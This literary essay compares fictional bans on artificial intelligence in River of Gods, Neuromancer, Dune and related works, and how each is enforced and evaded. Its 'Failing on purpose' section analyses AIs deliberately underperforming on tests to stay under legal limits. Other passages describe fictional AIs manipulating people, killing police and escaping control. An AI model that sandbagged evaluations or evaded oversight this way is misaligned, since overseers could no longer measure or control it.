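# Outlawed AI in fiction: Ian McDonald's Hamilton Acts compared with the Turing Police and the Butlerian Jihad

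## Three fictional bans and the reasons the stories give for them

Science fiction writers have often imagined a future in which people know how to build thinking machines but the law forbids it. In three such novels, the bans differ in form and in the fears behind them. In Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), the Butlerian Jihad was an ancient revolt that destroyed the thinking machines and left behind a religious ban on making more. In William Gibson's *Neuromancer* (1984), the Turing Police work for a treaty body called the Turing Registry and stop artificial intelligences from becoming more intelligent. In Ian McDonald's *River of Gods* (2004), the Hamilton Acts are an American-sponsored law against AI above a set level, and police called the Krishna Cops hunt any AI that breaks it.

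### The India of *River of Gods*

McDonald's ban is the most recent of the three and the most like a real law. Governments sign it or refuse to, trade negotiators bargain over it, and software owners complain about it.

The novel takes place around 15 August 2047, the hundredth anniversary of Indian independence. By then India has broken into a dozen rival states. The two that matter most are Bharat, whose capital is the holy city of Varanasi on the Ganges, and its neighbour Awadh, governed from Delhi. In the first chapter, available on Worlds Without End's *River of Gods* page, the monsoon has failed for three years, an Awadhi dam holds back much of what is left of the river, and Bharat is building a new capital. The two states are drifting into a war over water.

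Artificial intelligences, which McDonald calls "aeais", are everywhere in this India. They cast horoscopes, do the accounts and run children's toys. They also make up the cast of *Town and Country*, a soap opera that is the region's most popular entertainment. McDonald explains in SFFWorld's *Interview with Ian McDonald* that they play both the characters and the actors who play them, because the gossip about the stars matters as much as the show.

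The novel's large cast includes Mr Nandha, a Krishna Cop in Varanasi who tracks down and destroys unlicensed aeais. His service calls their destruction excommunication. He uses powerful aeais of his own, named after Hindu gods. Najia Askarzadah, a journalist, interviews one of the soap's stars. Thomas Lull, an American scientist, is hiding in a village in the south when he meets Aj, a young woman who seems to know strangers' pasts and futures and can stop a robot army by raising her hand.

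The Generation Three aeais are behind all of them. In his Strange Horizons review of the book, Mark Teppo puts their mental capacity at more than twenty thousand times the human baseline. He describes them as existing across the whole global network at once, whereas a person has a single point of view. They have taken refuge in Bharat. According to the reviewer for Vector (2006), the magazine of the British Science Fiction Association, *Town and Country* and all its players turn out to be part of one such mind, which uses the soap to work out how people make stories of their lives. Aj is also used for this kind of research.

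McDonald returned to this world in two novellas, "The Little Goddess" (2005) and "The Djinn's Wife" (2006), both told largely from the Awadhi side of the border. The narrator of the first is a Nepalese girl who spends her childhood as a Kumari, a living goddess, and loses her divinity the moment she bleeds. She ends up in Delhi's marriage market, marries badly, runs away, and becomes a smuggler for Ashok, a "dataraja", a man who owns and breeds aeais. Surgeons put processors in her skull so that she can carry his aeais into Bharat. In "The Djinn's Wife", a dancer, Esha, marries A.J. Rao, an aeai diplomat who is also a player in *Town and Country*. Both stories lead up to the day Awadh signs the Hamilton Acts, which makes Esha's husband an outlaw and the former goddess a fugitive.

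### Why anyone signs the Hamilton Acts

The usual account of the law's purpose is fear of being overtaken. Grant (2006), in *A journey into India's future*, a review of the novel, puts it this way: the US government tolerates useful AIs up to a certain complexity, and believes that above it they will outstrip their makers and perhaps destroy humanity. (Grant also calls the ban a United Nations decree. In the novellas it is looser than that. Washington promotes the Acts, and each Indian state decides for itself whether to ratify.)

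Ashok gives a second reason in McDonald's *The Little Goddess*. He says the Americans "go on about the mockery of a human soul" and regard software like his as the seed of Shaitan, the devil. Ashok is not a neutral witness, since he stands to lose his business and, when he makes the first remark, is also trying to impress a possible bride. Still, he mentions both views in passing, as common knowledge in Delhi, and nothing in the story contradicts him.

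These reasons would justify rather different laws. A law concerned with survival would judge an aeai by what it can do, while one concerned with blasphemy would judge it by how closely it resembles a person, so a feeble machine with perfectly human manners would be as offensive as a dangerous one. McDonald's characters grade aeais largely by how well they pass for human, which fits the worry about blasphemy better than the worry about survival.

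Awadh's government shares neither worry, as far as the reader can tell, and wants trade instead. The newspapers that the narrator reads in Delhi predict that Awadh will ratify in return for Favoured Nation status with the United States. Parliament is due to vote at ten, and the prime minister and the American ambassador are due to announce the trade package at noon. Ashok had thought ratification impossible, because Awadh depends on information technology and the Americans themselves need its high-level aeais for cryptography. His fallback was Bharat, which by his figures earns a quarter of its foreign exchange from licensing *Town and Country*. He is about half right, since Bharat's rulers never sign but bring in a weaker ban of their own to avoid antagonising America.

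The United States fears superhuman AI most, but most of that AI is on the other side of the world, and the states that have to enforce the ban do so for money or to avoid trouble. Whether the story justifies the American fear depends on what the Generation Threes are like, and reviewers disagree about that. In *River of Gods*, a review for the Libertarian Futurist Society's newsletter, Monsen (2007) describes them as being as indifferent to human concerns as people are to ants, but complains that McDonald fails to sustain this because his AIs end up behaving like humans or the gods of human myth. Teppo's review dwells on a passage in which an aeai has shown Najia the childhood she had suppressed. She decides that it acted out of "genuine" curiosity, a wish to understand something it had not invented. The passage supports Teppo, at least for that one aeai, which pries and manipulates people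 but does not seek the extinction that Washington dreads.

### Cyberpunk and *Neuromancer*

McDonald was open about writing in reply to cyberpunk, the 1980s strand of science fiction that mixed hackers, big corporations and cheap street-level technology. Bruce Sterling, who edited the cyberpunk anthology *Mirrorshades* (1986), wrote of distilling "the weak beer of space opera" into something stronger, and McDonald told SFFWorld that he wanted to do the same to "the weak beer of cyberpunk". Western companies were outsourcing work to India at the time, and his idea was to outsource cyberpunk too. He called the result "Khyberpunk" and described his general method as taking science fiction's stock devices and asking what a non-Western culture can do with them.

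An AI police force looks like such a device, but McDonald doesn't say so. The books he credits in the interview are Rudyard Kipling's *Kim* and John Brunner's *Stand on Zanzibar*, and he never mentions Gibson or the Turing Police. Monsen finds echoes of Gibson and several other cyberpunk writers in the novel. Shenoy (2016), in the Indian review *What'll India look like in 2047?*, compares the Krishna Cops to the police in the film *Blade Runner*. It is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that Mr Nandha derives from Gibson's agents.

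*Wintermute and Neuromancer, Godlike AIs* (Reiss-Davis, 2005) calls *Neuromancer* the first popular cyberpunk novel. It follows Case, a hacker who can no longer work because former employers damaged his nervous system. Armitage pays for the repair and hires him for a break-in, along with Molly, a bodyguard with blades under her fingernails. The real client is Wintermute, an AI that belongs to Tessier-Ashpool, a rich and decaying family firm with a villa in orbit. The Turing Registry tightly controls both Wintermute and the firm's second AI, Neuromancer. Wintermute wants Case to break the locks that keep the two AIs from merging, and they merge by the end of the book.

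The fan-made William Gibson Wiki lists some AIs in this world that are as intelligent as dogs, which rich people buy as pets, and a few much cleverer ones, mostly held by armies and corporations. An AI can hold citizenship while a company owns its hardware and software. Case's adviser, the Dixie Flatline, a recording of a dead hacker's mind, finds this arrangement funny. He compares it to someone owning your brain and your knowledge while your thoughts have Swiss citizenship.

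Dixie also gives the reason for the ban. The Turing people will wipe any AI that starts working out how to make itself smarter, because "Nobody trusts those fuckers, you know that." He doesn't say what a smarter AI would do, and he assumes that Case shares this general mistrust. Later in the book, when Turing agents arrest Case, one of them is angrier and more specific. She tells him that he has no care for his own species, and that people dreamed for thousands of years of making pacts with demons and only now can. Her language is close to that of McDonald's Americans with their Shaitan, though Gibson was writing twenty years earlier and his agent is French-speaking and presumably secular.

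Dixie describes a rule against growth. LitCharts' *Turing Police*, an entry in an online study guide, adds self-awareness to the list of things the agency tries to prevent, which seems a little off. Wintermute already schemes, lies and hires staff while it is still under Turing's control, so if self-awareness were the offence, the police would have had grounds to act years earlier.

The agency's name refers to Alan Turing, the British mathematician, and to the test he proposed in 1950. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and tries to decide which is which. If the judge can't reliably tell, the machine passes. Turing offered this as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too vague to be worth discussing. The test measures how well a machine imitates a person, so it would not detect the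 ability to improve itself, which is what Gibson's police guard against.

McDonald's world relies on the Turing test much more heavily, and one of its aeais raises the obvious objection. The aeai soap star whom Najia interviews tells her that any aeai clever enough to pass a Turing test is clever enough "to know to fail it", a line that Shenoy singles out. The test only works if the candidate wants to pass, but under the Hamilton Acts an aeai that scores too high is destroyed, so the aeais the police most want to catch have the best reason to underperform.

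### *Dune* and its two Jihads

*Dune* takes place in a far-future empire of noble houses. Its hero, Paul Atreides, moves with his family to the desert planet Arrakis, the only source of a drug that makes interstellar travel possible. The empire has spaceships but no computers, because humanity destroyed and banned thinking machines some ten thousand years earlier. Specially trained people called Mentats do the calculating instead.

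Herbert gives the reason for the Butlerian Jihad's ban in the opening chapter of *Dune*. After putting Paul through a test of pain, an old woman of the Bene Gesserit, a powerful sisterhood, explains why such tests exist. She says people once handed their thinking over to machines in the hope of becoming free, "But that only permitted other men with machines to enslave them." She then calls the machines a crutch and says that losing it forced human minds to develop.

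The enslavers in the old woman's account are human beings. Popular Science's *'Dune' tried to warn us against AI* follows this reading, in which people feared whoever designed and controlled the AI more than the AI itself, and describes a ruling class of technocrats that presided over all of society. That is a fair guess at what the old woman means, but she doesn't tell Paul that much. Herbert gave very few details about the Jihad. In a later novel, *God Emperor of Dune* (1981), the emperor Leto II says its target was "a machine-attitude as much as the machines", which puts some of the blame on the users for letting devices judge for them.

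Popular Science also suggests that Herbert had a practical reason for the ban. Because AI was abolished ten thousand years before the story begins, he didn't have to imagine what it would be like by then, and could write about what really interested him, including power and the structure of societies.

The other version comes from *Dune: The Butlerian Jihad*, a prequel that Herbert's son Brian Herbert and Kevin J. Anderson published in 2002, sixteen years after Herbert's death. In it, a machine empire under a computer mind called Omnius rules over enslaved human populations, and the Jihad is a war of liberation against robots. The television series *Dune: Prophecy* draws on this version for its battle scenes. The prequels' account has some basis in Frank Herbert's glossary, which defines the Jihad as a crusade against "computers, thinking machines, and conscious robots", although he never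 has the robots in charge.

People who write about *Dune* often merge the original books' account with the prequel's. Spry's Space.com explainer, *What was the War of the Thinking Machines in 'Dune: Prophecy'?*, opens with a picture of a war robot firing on a crowd of fleeing people, directly above the line about men with machines enslaving other men. Further down, Spry notes that the original books describe something more like over-reliance, which tempted those with the machines to dominate those without, and that the battlefield scenes come from the prequel. But a reader who stops after the first few paragraphs will still think that the robots did the enslaving.

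The same confusion affects the name. Many readers assume that "Butlerian" refers to Samuel Butler, the English writer who published a letter in 1863 calling for war to the death against machines. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a country has destroyed its advanced machinery after a professor persuaded the inhabitants that machines were evolving and would supplant them. The likeness is strong, but others flatly deny the connection, and *Dune* itself never explains the word. The prequels provide a Butler family, and Spry says the war was named after Manion Butler. That explains the name within the prequels, but a book from 2002 is poor evidence of what Frank Herbert had in mind in 1965.

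Samuel Butler is still the better guess for the source of the name "Butlerian", if only because of *Erewhon*, but he is a poor guide to what Herbert meant. The professor in *Erewhon* fears that machines will outgrow the people who made them, which is much closer to the American position in *River of Gods* than to anything the Reverend Mother tells Paul in *Dune*.

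## What each ban forbids and where it draws the line

Acting on the professor's warning, the people of *Erewhon* destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years and forbid all further inventions and improvements. They choose that cutoff after years of wrangling over the mangle, a device that washerwomen used for pressing laundry. The authorities finally rule that the mangle is dangerous, and 271 years is just long enough to include it.

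An inspector in Erewhon only needs to know when a machine was invented, so the rule is easy to enforce. But a machine's age has little to do with how dangerous it is. The narrator, a traveller from outside, gets into trouble with a magistrate over his pocket watch. Even the professor doesn't think the condemned machines are harmful. He writes, "I fear none of the existing machines", and explains that he fears how fast they are turning into something else. The ban on improvements addresses that fear more directly, but it is much harder to administer because somebody has to decide whether a sharper plough counts as an improvement.

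### The level scale

The Hamilton Acts restrict aeais by intelligence instead of age. Every aeai has a level, and the law forbids those above a certain level. In "The Little Goddess", McDonald defines only one of the levels. Ashok, the aeai breeder, says that a Level 2.8 can pass as human 99 percent of the time. Vector's reviewer gives the figure as 95 percent.

Neither figure comes with a judge or a time limit. Turing specified both in 1950, when he predicted that by about 2000 an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of making the right identification after five minutes. Without those details, "99 percent" could describe an extraordinary mind or a simple program that takes food orders over a poor phone connection.

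The scale rises very steeply between 2.8 and Generation Three. An aeai at 2.8 can impersonate one person almost perfectly, but an aeai just 0.2 higher is far beyond all people, by a factor of twenty thousand according to Strange Horizons. Equal steps on the scale therefore can't stand for equal amounts of anything, even though the decimals look like a measurement.

Level 2.5 is even less clear. Some readers of the novel think it is the point at which an aeai can pass a Turing test. The narrator of "The Little Goddess", who has been reading the opinion columns in Delhi, says the Acts will outlaw every aeai "more intelligent than a langur monkey". These can't both be right, since no monkey could pass a Turing test. The langur comparison may be a newspaper exaggeration, but the one Level 2.6 aeai that the reader meets is closer to the monkey. It is an astrology program that Ashok loads into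 the processors in the narrator's skull. When she asks who it is, it can't answer, because, she says, it isn't sentient. Ashok calls it "not very smart" and says it knows only about horoscopes.

### Where the Hamilton Acts cut

Ashok puts the legal limit at 2.5, but he is repeating hearsay ("Word is") well before Awadh's parliament votes on the Acts. According to Vector, Awadh outlaws anything above 2.8. Shenoy puts the limit at Level 3 and links it to the ability to pass the Turing test.

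The story makes Level 3 very unlikely as Washington's limit. If a 2.8 already passes as human nearly all the time, passing can't be what distinguishes a 3. Bharat's law, which bans all aeais over 2.8 and requires a licence for everything else, is also evidence against it. The narrator calls that law a compromise, but if Washington's limit were 3, it would be stricter than the law Bharat had turned down.

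The same argument works against 2.8, though less decisively. With both limits at 2.8, Bharat would have copied the American ban and added licensing on top, which would be a strange compromise. A limit of 2.5 fits both the politics and Ashok's behaviour. He describes his stable as Level 2.75 and pays to have a 2.6 carried out of the country. A limit of 2.8 would not have banned either.

Vector's reviewer may have mistaken Bharat's number for Awadh's, or may have found 2.8 in "The Djinn's Wife", which covers the same ratification. McDonald may also not have kept careful count. The best reading of "The Little Goddess" is 2.5, but that rests on a smuggler's rumour and some inference, because nobody in the story reads out the law.

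The choice matters a good deal to anyone who owns an aeai:

| Aeai in "The Little Goddess" | Awadh, if the Acts cut at 2.5 | Awadh, if they cut at 2.8 | Awadh, if they cut at 3 | Bharat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astrology program, Level 2.6 | illegal | legal | legal | needs a licence |
| Ashok's stable, Level 2.75 | illegal | legal | legal | needs a licence |
| Cryptography aeais, Level 2.8 | illegal | legal | legal | needs a licence |
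| A courier's programs, Level 2.85 | illegal | illegal | legal | illegal |

On the 2.5 reading, the astrology program becomes contraband in Delhi once Awadh ratifies. In Varanasi, a train ride away, its owner could apply for a licence and run it openly, though Ashok's agent there presumably hasn't applied. On a later trip the narrator notices a nervous young man carrying what she takes to be a couple of specialist 2.85s on his palmer, a computer worn as a glove. Those are illegal at both ends of his journey, though they exceed Bharat's limit by only 0.05.

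### Measuring a level

An inspector would have to be able to tell a legal 2.8 aeai from an illegal 2.85. Ashok says a 2.8 passes as human in 99 percent of conversations. Suppose a 2.85 passes in 99.5 percent, a figure invented here for illustration. The legal aeai would then have about a 37 percent chance of passing in all of a hundred conversations (0.99^100), and the illegal one about a 61 percent chance. A spotless record would therefore be weak evidence of which one the inspector was testing. He would need roughly two thousand conversations with each to tell them apart with reasonable confidence.

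Nobody in the story does anything like this. Every aeai level in it comes from Ashok or from the narrator, who learned the trade from him, so the only people shown grading aeais are smugglers.

Even an accurate level would measure intelligence, which is a poor guide to harm. One of the narrator's guardians in Kathmandu tells her that the machines hunting for plotters above the city are clever enough to fly and hunt "and not much else". Earlier the same day, one of the king's robots beheaded a man in the street. A law like the Hamilton Acts would allow machines of such low intelligence. But Nasatya, a medical aeai, is presumably illegal, since Ashok has the narrator smuggle it. With its help she recognises coeliac disease in a screaming baby on a bus and tells the mother to stop feeding the baby bread.

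It is also unclear what counts as one aeai. Ashok's last shipment is five aeais, which he loads into the narrator's head together as overlays that share core code. An inspector could reasonably count them as five programs or one. The narrator says of the astrology program that there was no longer a place where the aeai ended and she began, so perhaps the inspector should grade her as well.

The same objection applies to Bharat's licensing scheme on a much larger scale. The stars of *Town and Country* look like separate performers, so an official could grade and license each one correctly and still miss the single Generation Three AI behind them all.

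The *Horizon* video games, which began with *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017), use a simpler version of McDonald's design. In their backstory, a law called the Turing Act limits AI to 0.6 on a Turing score. If 1 means a machine that nobody can tell from a person, which seems the natural reading, then 0.6 leaves enough margin that a small error in the score wouldn't matter much. But the margin doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing. In these games, a swarm of military robots destroys life on Earth. The robots build copies of themselves, use living matter as fuel and stop obeying the company that made them, and none of this requires skill at conversation. GAIA, the AI that later restores life, becomes attached to people and is presumably far over the limit.

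### Gibson's ban on improvement

The Turing Police in *Neuromancer* enforce a ban on making AIs smarter, which needs no fixed limit on intelligence. They arrest Case for "conspiracy to augment an artificial intelligence", but Wintermute's existing intelligence is legal. AIs can earn money and buy themselves time "to write cookbooks or whatever", as Dixie puts it, as long as they don't try to become smarter.

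This spares the police from deciding how intelligent is too intelligent. They need to compare the same AI before and after a change. That is still hard, because an AI that does a job for ten years will probably get better at it, and somebody has to decide when experience becomes augmentation. The rule also preserves the inequalities that existed when it took effect. A firm that already owns a brilliant AI can keep it, while a rival who improves a dull one to half that standard commits a crime.

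Wintermute's plan uses a more specific gap. It wants to merge with Neuromancer, and the Registry already knows about both. An inspector who examined each of them on the morning of the merger would find nothing added to either, since all the growth comes from joining them. This is the same problem as in *Town and Country*, but Gibson's police can handle it better than Bharat's because a conspiracy charge lets them act on a plan. They can build the case from people's actions, such as hiring someone to break a lock, without measuring the AI.

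The Turing Police do need to know whether a plan is the AI's own or its owner's. Dixie calls autonomy "the bugaboo" with AIs, and says he can't see how anyone would distinguish a move by the parent company from one the AI makes on its own. Wintermute works through Armitage, who pays people and gives orders like any other employer. If Tessier-Ashpool had ordered the same break-in, the evidence would look much the same to an outsider.

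### Herbert's commandment

The ban in *Dune* is a line of scripture from the Orange Catholic Bible, with neither a scale nor a baseline. Paul recites it to the old woman who has just tested him: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a man's mind". The novel's glossary has "a human mind" instead of "a man's mind". The old woman tells Paul that the text should have forbidden making a machine "to counterfeit a human mind".

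The amendment would narrow the ban, because a likeness can be partial and unintended, while a counterfeit is made to pass for the real thing. A pocket calculator is like a mind in that it can add, but the old woman's wording would probably allow it. The same wording would plainly forbid one of McDonald's soap stars. The empire seems to follow the broader reading, since it has no computers. Its Mentats are lawful because the commandment is about machines, and a person may calculate as much as he likes.

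No instrument measures likeness, so only whoever has authority over the scripture can settle a doubtful case. Their answers appear to vary, so an inventor in this empire can't be sure in advance whether a new device is a sin. According to the glossary, Ix and Richese, two planets famous for their machines, escaped the worst of the Jihad. Herbert doesn't explain how, and instead refers the reader to a fictional history book.

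The Orange Catholic Bible's ban on machines "in the likeness of a human mind" sets no numerical limit, so nobody can build a machine to come in just under it. But unlike a numerical limit, the wording arguably permits a machine of any power if it thinks in a thoroughly inhuman way. It might therefore permit McDonald's Generation Threes, whose minds are spread across a whole network.

### Failing on purpose

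The soap star tells Najia that any aeai able to pass a Turing test knows enough to fail one. This is a problem for every rule that relies on testing how a machine performs, which certainly includes the Turing Act, and also the Hamilton Acts if anyone assigns levels by testing.

The reason is that an aeai can produce any score up to its true level, so a test result gives the inspector only a minimum. If the aeai stumbles in conversation, the transcript looks the same whether it can't do better or chose not to. If the law bans scores above 2.8, an aeai whose true level is 3 can stay legal by scoring 2.8. Lowering the limit to 2.5 would catch more of the simple programs, but the level 3 aeai could still pass by scoring 2.5.

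The remark is overstated as a generalization. To fail on purpose, an aeai has to realise that it is being tested, know what happens to those that score too high, care about the outcome, and imitate a weaker program convincingly. Being good at conversation guarantees none of this. A Level 2.8 could charm everybody without ever having heard of the Krishna Cops. But this doesn't help the police much, because the aeais that don't fail on purpose will tend to be the less capable ones, which makes the test most reliable for programs like the astrology aeai and least reliable for a Generation Three.

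Rules that depend on something other than performance are harder to evade by underperforming. A mangle's year of invention is the same however badly it works, and Case's dealings with Armitage are evidence of conspiracy however stupid Wintermute pretends to be. But Gibson's rule is also vulnerable wherever the police have to compare an AI with its earlier self, since an AI that held back on both occasions could have grown enormously in between with no change in its score.

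An aeai in effect explains all this to Najia, and Shenoy notes that she does not grasp its importance. The aeai is the number one soap actor in Bharat, and its job is to imitate people in front of a national audience.

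## How the bans are enforced, evaded and paid for

The AI soap star can be frank with a journalist because it works in Bharat, whose government won't sign the Hamilton Acts. According to Green Man Review's *Ian McDonald’s River of Gods*, the United States banned AIs above level 2.5, the level at which they can seem human 75 percent of the time, and then threatened trade sanctions against countries that didn't adopt similar limits. Thomas Lull, the scientist hiding in the south, apparently fought the restrictions and lost before he disappeared.

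### Buying Awadh's vote

The trade announcement is scheduled for noon, two hours after Awadh's parliament votes, which only makes sense if nobody expects the vote to fail. The two governments had settled the matter well before the vote. In McDonald's "The Little Goddess", "a man in an Indian suit" shakes hands in Delhi with "a man in an American suit" and announces a Special Relationship while the narrator is still recovering from surgery in Kerala.

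Ashok, the aeai breeder, knows that in a drought parliament will listen to a family whose dam will guarantee its water supply for fifty years, not to a software man whose aeais disgust the Americans. He seems to mean the Narayans, the family of the husband the narrator has just run away from, so he is also explaining why he can't shelter her for long.

Before parliament votes, Krishna Cops are already patrolling the platforms of Delhi station with robots and with guns that can kill both people and aeais. Rumours also help enforce the ban. People in Delhi hear that the government has already signed, that police are searching house to house, that children's aeai toys are illegal and that American marines are on their way. McDonald doesn't say which of these rumours are true, but Ashok has packed up his furniture before parliament meets.

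Bharat's compromise, a weaker ban with Krishna Cops at airports and railway stations, seems meant to placate Washington. The narrator compares it to "trying to hold back the Ganga with your fingers". But on the morning of Awadh's vote, the Varanasi police scan every passenger off the night train from Delhi, then raid the house of Ashok's agent. The television news presents the arrests as a gesture of friendship between Bharat and Awadh, although the two countries are close to war. Bharat is a haven for the aeais that earn it money, but smugglers can't count on the same tolerance.

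### The Krishna Cops' own aeais

Mr Nandha, the Krishna Cop in *River of Gods*, carries what Strange Horizons calls a "god gun", which works against both people and machines and holds digital versions of Hindu deities. Shenoy names four of them, Saraswati, Ganesha, Kali and Indra, and says they are more powerful than the aeais he hunts. If so, some of these deities must exceed the legal limit, and Bharat's ban works like many gun laws, which let the police keep weapons that other people must give up. In that case, the ban also can't get rid of powerful aeais altogether, because the state needs them to enforce it.

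A reader review on LibraryCat quotes a scene outside a factory with a rogue aeai inside. A worker has panicked, shouted about a djinn and fled into the alley, where something has apparently run him over. Mr Nandha rejects the word "djinn" and thinks of the aeai as a "meme", one of the "non-material replicators" along with jokes, rumours and nursery rhymes. This helps to explain why he destroys aeais instead of arresting them, since a prison can't hold something that spreads by copying itself.

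### Aeais in a courier's head

Ashok hides the contraband inside a person to get it past the scanners. Two men operate on the narrator aboard a converted gas carrier, anchored beyond the reach of Kerala's patrol boats. They open her skull and send tiny robots through her brain to build computers out of protein. Most of their customers are Western militaries, so the countries behind the ban help fund the smugglers' surgeons. The chips show up only on the highest-resolution scans, and Ashok is counting on nobody looking closely at another young woman travelling to find a husband.

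Ashok needs this particular young woman because, as a child, she was a living goddess in Kathmandu and coped by splitting herself into a girl and a deity. He calls this dissociative disorder, says it's an adaptation and not an illness, and tells her that nobody else could endure a second mind in their head. He loads an aeai by touching a gloved finger to her forehead, and his agent in Varanasi removes it the same way. Over one season she carries an accountant, a tax consultant, a wedding planner and an air traffic controller, and feels bereft each time the agent takes one away.

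After noticing the Krishna Cops at Delhi station, Ashok switches between planes, trains, country buses and a chauffeured Mercedes. The nervous young man with the 2.85s shares one of her flights and keeps checking his breast pocket. When the Varanasi police close in on him at passport control, he runs and they draw their guns. By then an immigration officer has glanced at Ashok's papers and let her through.

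On the last trip, she carries five aeais at once and finds Krishna Cops scanning everyone at the station exit. One of the five is Maya, an architectural program the police want to destroy. It once rendered a simulation of this station and remembers a drain behind the tea stall, so she gets past the police by crawling out through the sewage.

The agent jumps from a balcony during the raid, but a police robot chases her down an alley and beheads her. The five aeais are still in the narrator's head, so the agent can't have been carrying them. A news channel then shows Ashok in plastic handcuffs. The narrator empties his bank account and takes a series of buses to Nepal. One breaks down there, and an engineering aeai guides her hands as she repairs it. The story ends as she heads for the mountains, where she plans to mend machines and heal people.

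The police have broken up the smuggling ring, killed a young woman and arrested the owner, but all five aeais have escaped.

### The Turing Police and Wintermute

The Turing Police in *Neuromancer* are better detectives, mainly because they look for odd human behaviour. According to the William Gibson Wiki, their investigation begins with the operator of an illegal clinic in Chiba City, Japan, who performs a groundbreaking operation, applies for seven basic patents and acquires a controlling interest in three medical research consortiums. The agents regard this as Wintermute's first mistake. They follow the team to the Sprawl, the huge city of the American east coast, and link it to a riot at the media company Sense/Net. Sense/Net checks its inventory at their request and finds that the recording of Dixie's mind is missing. The agents then trace the team to Istanbul and on to Freeside, an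 orbital resort, where three of them arrest Case in his hotel room.

The Turing Police get their authority from treaties. Roland, one of the three agents, tells Case that the treaties allow "a great deal of flexibility", and that the agents create more when they need it. He offers Case a choice between going to Switzerland as a minor figure in the trial of an artificial intelligence and going home to face charges over a riot in which people died. McDonald's Krishna Cops never mention putting an aeai on trial.

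The Registry's last resort is a physical weapon. "Every AI ever built has an electromagnetic shotgun wired to its forehead," Dixie explains. Somebody has to decide to fire it, though, and nobody in the novel does. Gibson doesn't say why, but perhaps the agents want a case that will stand up in court before they destroy a rich company's property. If so, the delay gives Wintermute time to take over machines in the resort's gardens and kill all three agents before they can get Case away.

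Wintermute needs people, though, because a spoken password opens the lock that keeps it from merging with Neuromancer, and its makers built it so that it can't know the word. Armitage, who hires the team, is a personality that Wintermute assembled in the mind of a ruined soldier. Case has sacs of toxin in his blood vessels that will undo the repair to his nerves if he doesn't finish the job. Wintermute can work through people this way because Case needs the cure and many others need the money, and a device wired to its hardware doesn't remove either need.

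### Ten thousand years without computers

*Dune* has no equivalent of the Turing Police, yet its ban has lasted about ten thousand years, partly because the commandment against thinking machines is scripture. Children grow up with it, so most people never want what it forbids. The Hamilton Acts have no such support in Delhi, where people live among useful aeais until a trade deal outlaws some of them.

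Powerful groups have also come to depend on the ban. The old woman who tests Paul says that after the revolt people founded schools to train human abilities, and that the main survivors are her own Bene Gesserit and the Spacing Guild. The Guild's navigators take the drug from Arrakis to foresee a safe path between the stars, giving the Guild a monopoly on interstellar travel. Mentats advise the noble houses that govern the planets under an emperor. A cheap navigation computer would ruin the Guild, and a good analytical one would put the Mentats out of work. Herbert doesn't state this argument, but it explains the ban's survival better than piety alone.

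The replacements have their own drawbacks. A Mentat is a person, so an enemy can capture one. Baron Harkonnen secretly poisons Thufir Hawat, the Mentat of Paul's family, and keeps him alive with doses of antidote to use his mind. People had revolted because men with machines enslaved others, but the society that followed is feudal, with hereditary rulers and, on some worlds, slaves.

Ix, one of the planets that escaped the worst of the Jihad, keeps making machines that test the limits of the ban. In *God Emperor of Dune*, set some 3,500 years after the first book, even Leto II, who rules as both emperor and god, uses an Ixian device to record his thoughts. In *Heretics of Dune* (1984), set about 1,500 years after that, Ixian navigation machines have broken the Guild's monopoly. The ban weakens without being overthrown, because Ix keeps offering useful machines that violate it only slightly,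 and customers as powerful as Leto buy them.

### How the hunted AIs escape

The Generation Threes in *River of Gods* also rely on human business. Through an investment firm called Odeco, they have been funding Ray Power, the Bharati energy company. Ray Power's research arm has a particle collider meant to draw energy from other universes, and the aeais use the experiment to leave for a universe of their own. The Krishna Cops could not have stopped this by scanning passengers at a railway station, but a financial audit might have. The Turing agents would at least have known to look at business records, since they noticed a clinic owner's patents.

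Wintermute stays and merges with Neuromancer, and the merged AI becomes, in effect, the whole matrix, the world's computer network. It has found another of its kind in the Alpha Centauri system and seems more interested in that than in ruling anyone. When Case asks how things are different now, it tells him that they aren't, and he goes back to work.

Both police forces fail, but the disaster they feared doesn't follow. This is weak evidence against the bans, since the novelists chose the outcomes. A Turing agent who knew only what Wintermute had done before the merger would have had good reason to expect worse.

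### A husband outside the law

"The Djinn's Wife" shows how the Hamilton Acts affect a marriage. Esha marries A.J. Rao, an aeai diplomat, in the wedding of the season. Vector's reviewer quotes an elderly relative who says it is "like marrying a Muslim, or even a Christian", and that Rao isn't a real person. The marriage is already under strain when Awadh signs the Acts, which the reviewer blames partly on a resistance to change. The new law makes Rao a rogue overnight, although he has done nothing different.

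The reviewer suggests that the outcome of both novellas depends on how far the heroine will let aeais become part of her. The former goddess takes five into herself and finds a life she can bear, while Esha can't go as far. That seems right, so the law isn't the only thing that separates Esha from her husband, but it does take away whatever time they might have had to work things out.

Grant reads the hunted aeais as "symbols for any discriminated group". Rao fits this reading well. The Acts condemn him for what he is, and the relative's remark adds him to a list of unsuitable outsiders that already includes two human religions. The novel has human outcasts too, and mobs in Varanasi attack Muslims and "nutes", people who have had their gender surgically removed. An aeai tells Najia that it is made of memory and asks how that makes it different from her.

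The reading fits most of the contraband less well. Ashok's astrology program isn't sentient, so deleting it would wrong nobody except its owner. The comparison also obscures the fact that the Generation Threes really are far more capable than any human, whereas persecutors usually exaggerate the power of the people they persecute.

### The case for the police

A Krishna Cop defending the bans could start with what the Generation Threes do in Bharat. N.K. Jivanjee, the Hindu nationalist leader who feeds Najia her stories, turns out to be another character played by an aeai. The scandal he helps expose brings down the government, the prime minister is assassinated, and riots follow. The aeai may well have acted out of curiosity or a wish to escape rather than malice, but people still died.

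He could add that an appealing aeai may still be harmful. Rao is a player in *Town and Country*, so he is presumably part of the Generation Three mind behind the show. Vector's reviewer leaves open how much of the romance that mind staged. Esha believes she has a husband, but she can't check whether she has married someone or taken part in an experiment. The police can't check either, and if they wait until they can, it may be too late to act.

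Gibson's Turing agents have an even stronger case, because Wintermute kills to become smarter. It kills three officers making an arrest and discards Armitage, the man whose mind it rebuilt, by ejecting him into space.

These arguments are good reasons to stop a Wintermute or a Generation Three, but the Krishna Cops catch small offenders because those are the ones they can catch. The arguments do little to justify what happens to the people in "The Little Goddess", where the police kill a smuggler's assistant over programs that include a nutritionist.

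### Two bans that begin with an attack

As far as the reader learns, the governments in *River of Gods* and *Neuromancer* ban AI as a precaution, before it has done anything terrible. Two screen works start with a catastrophe instead.

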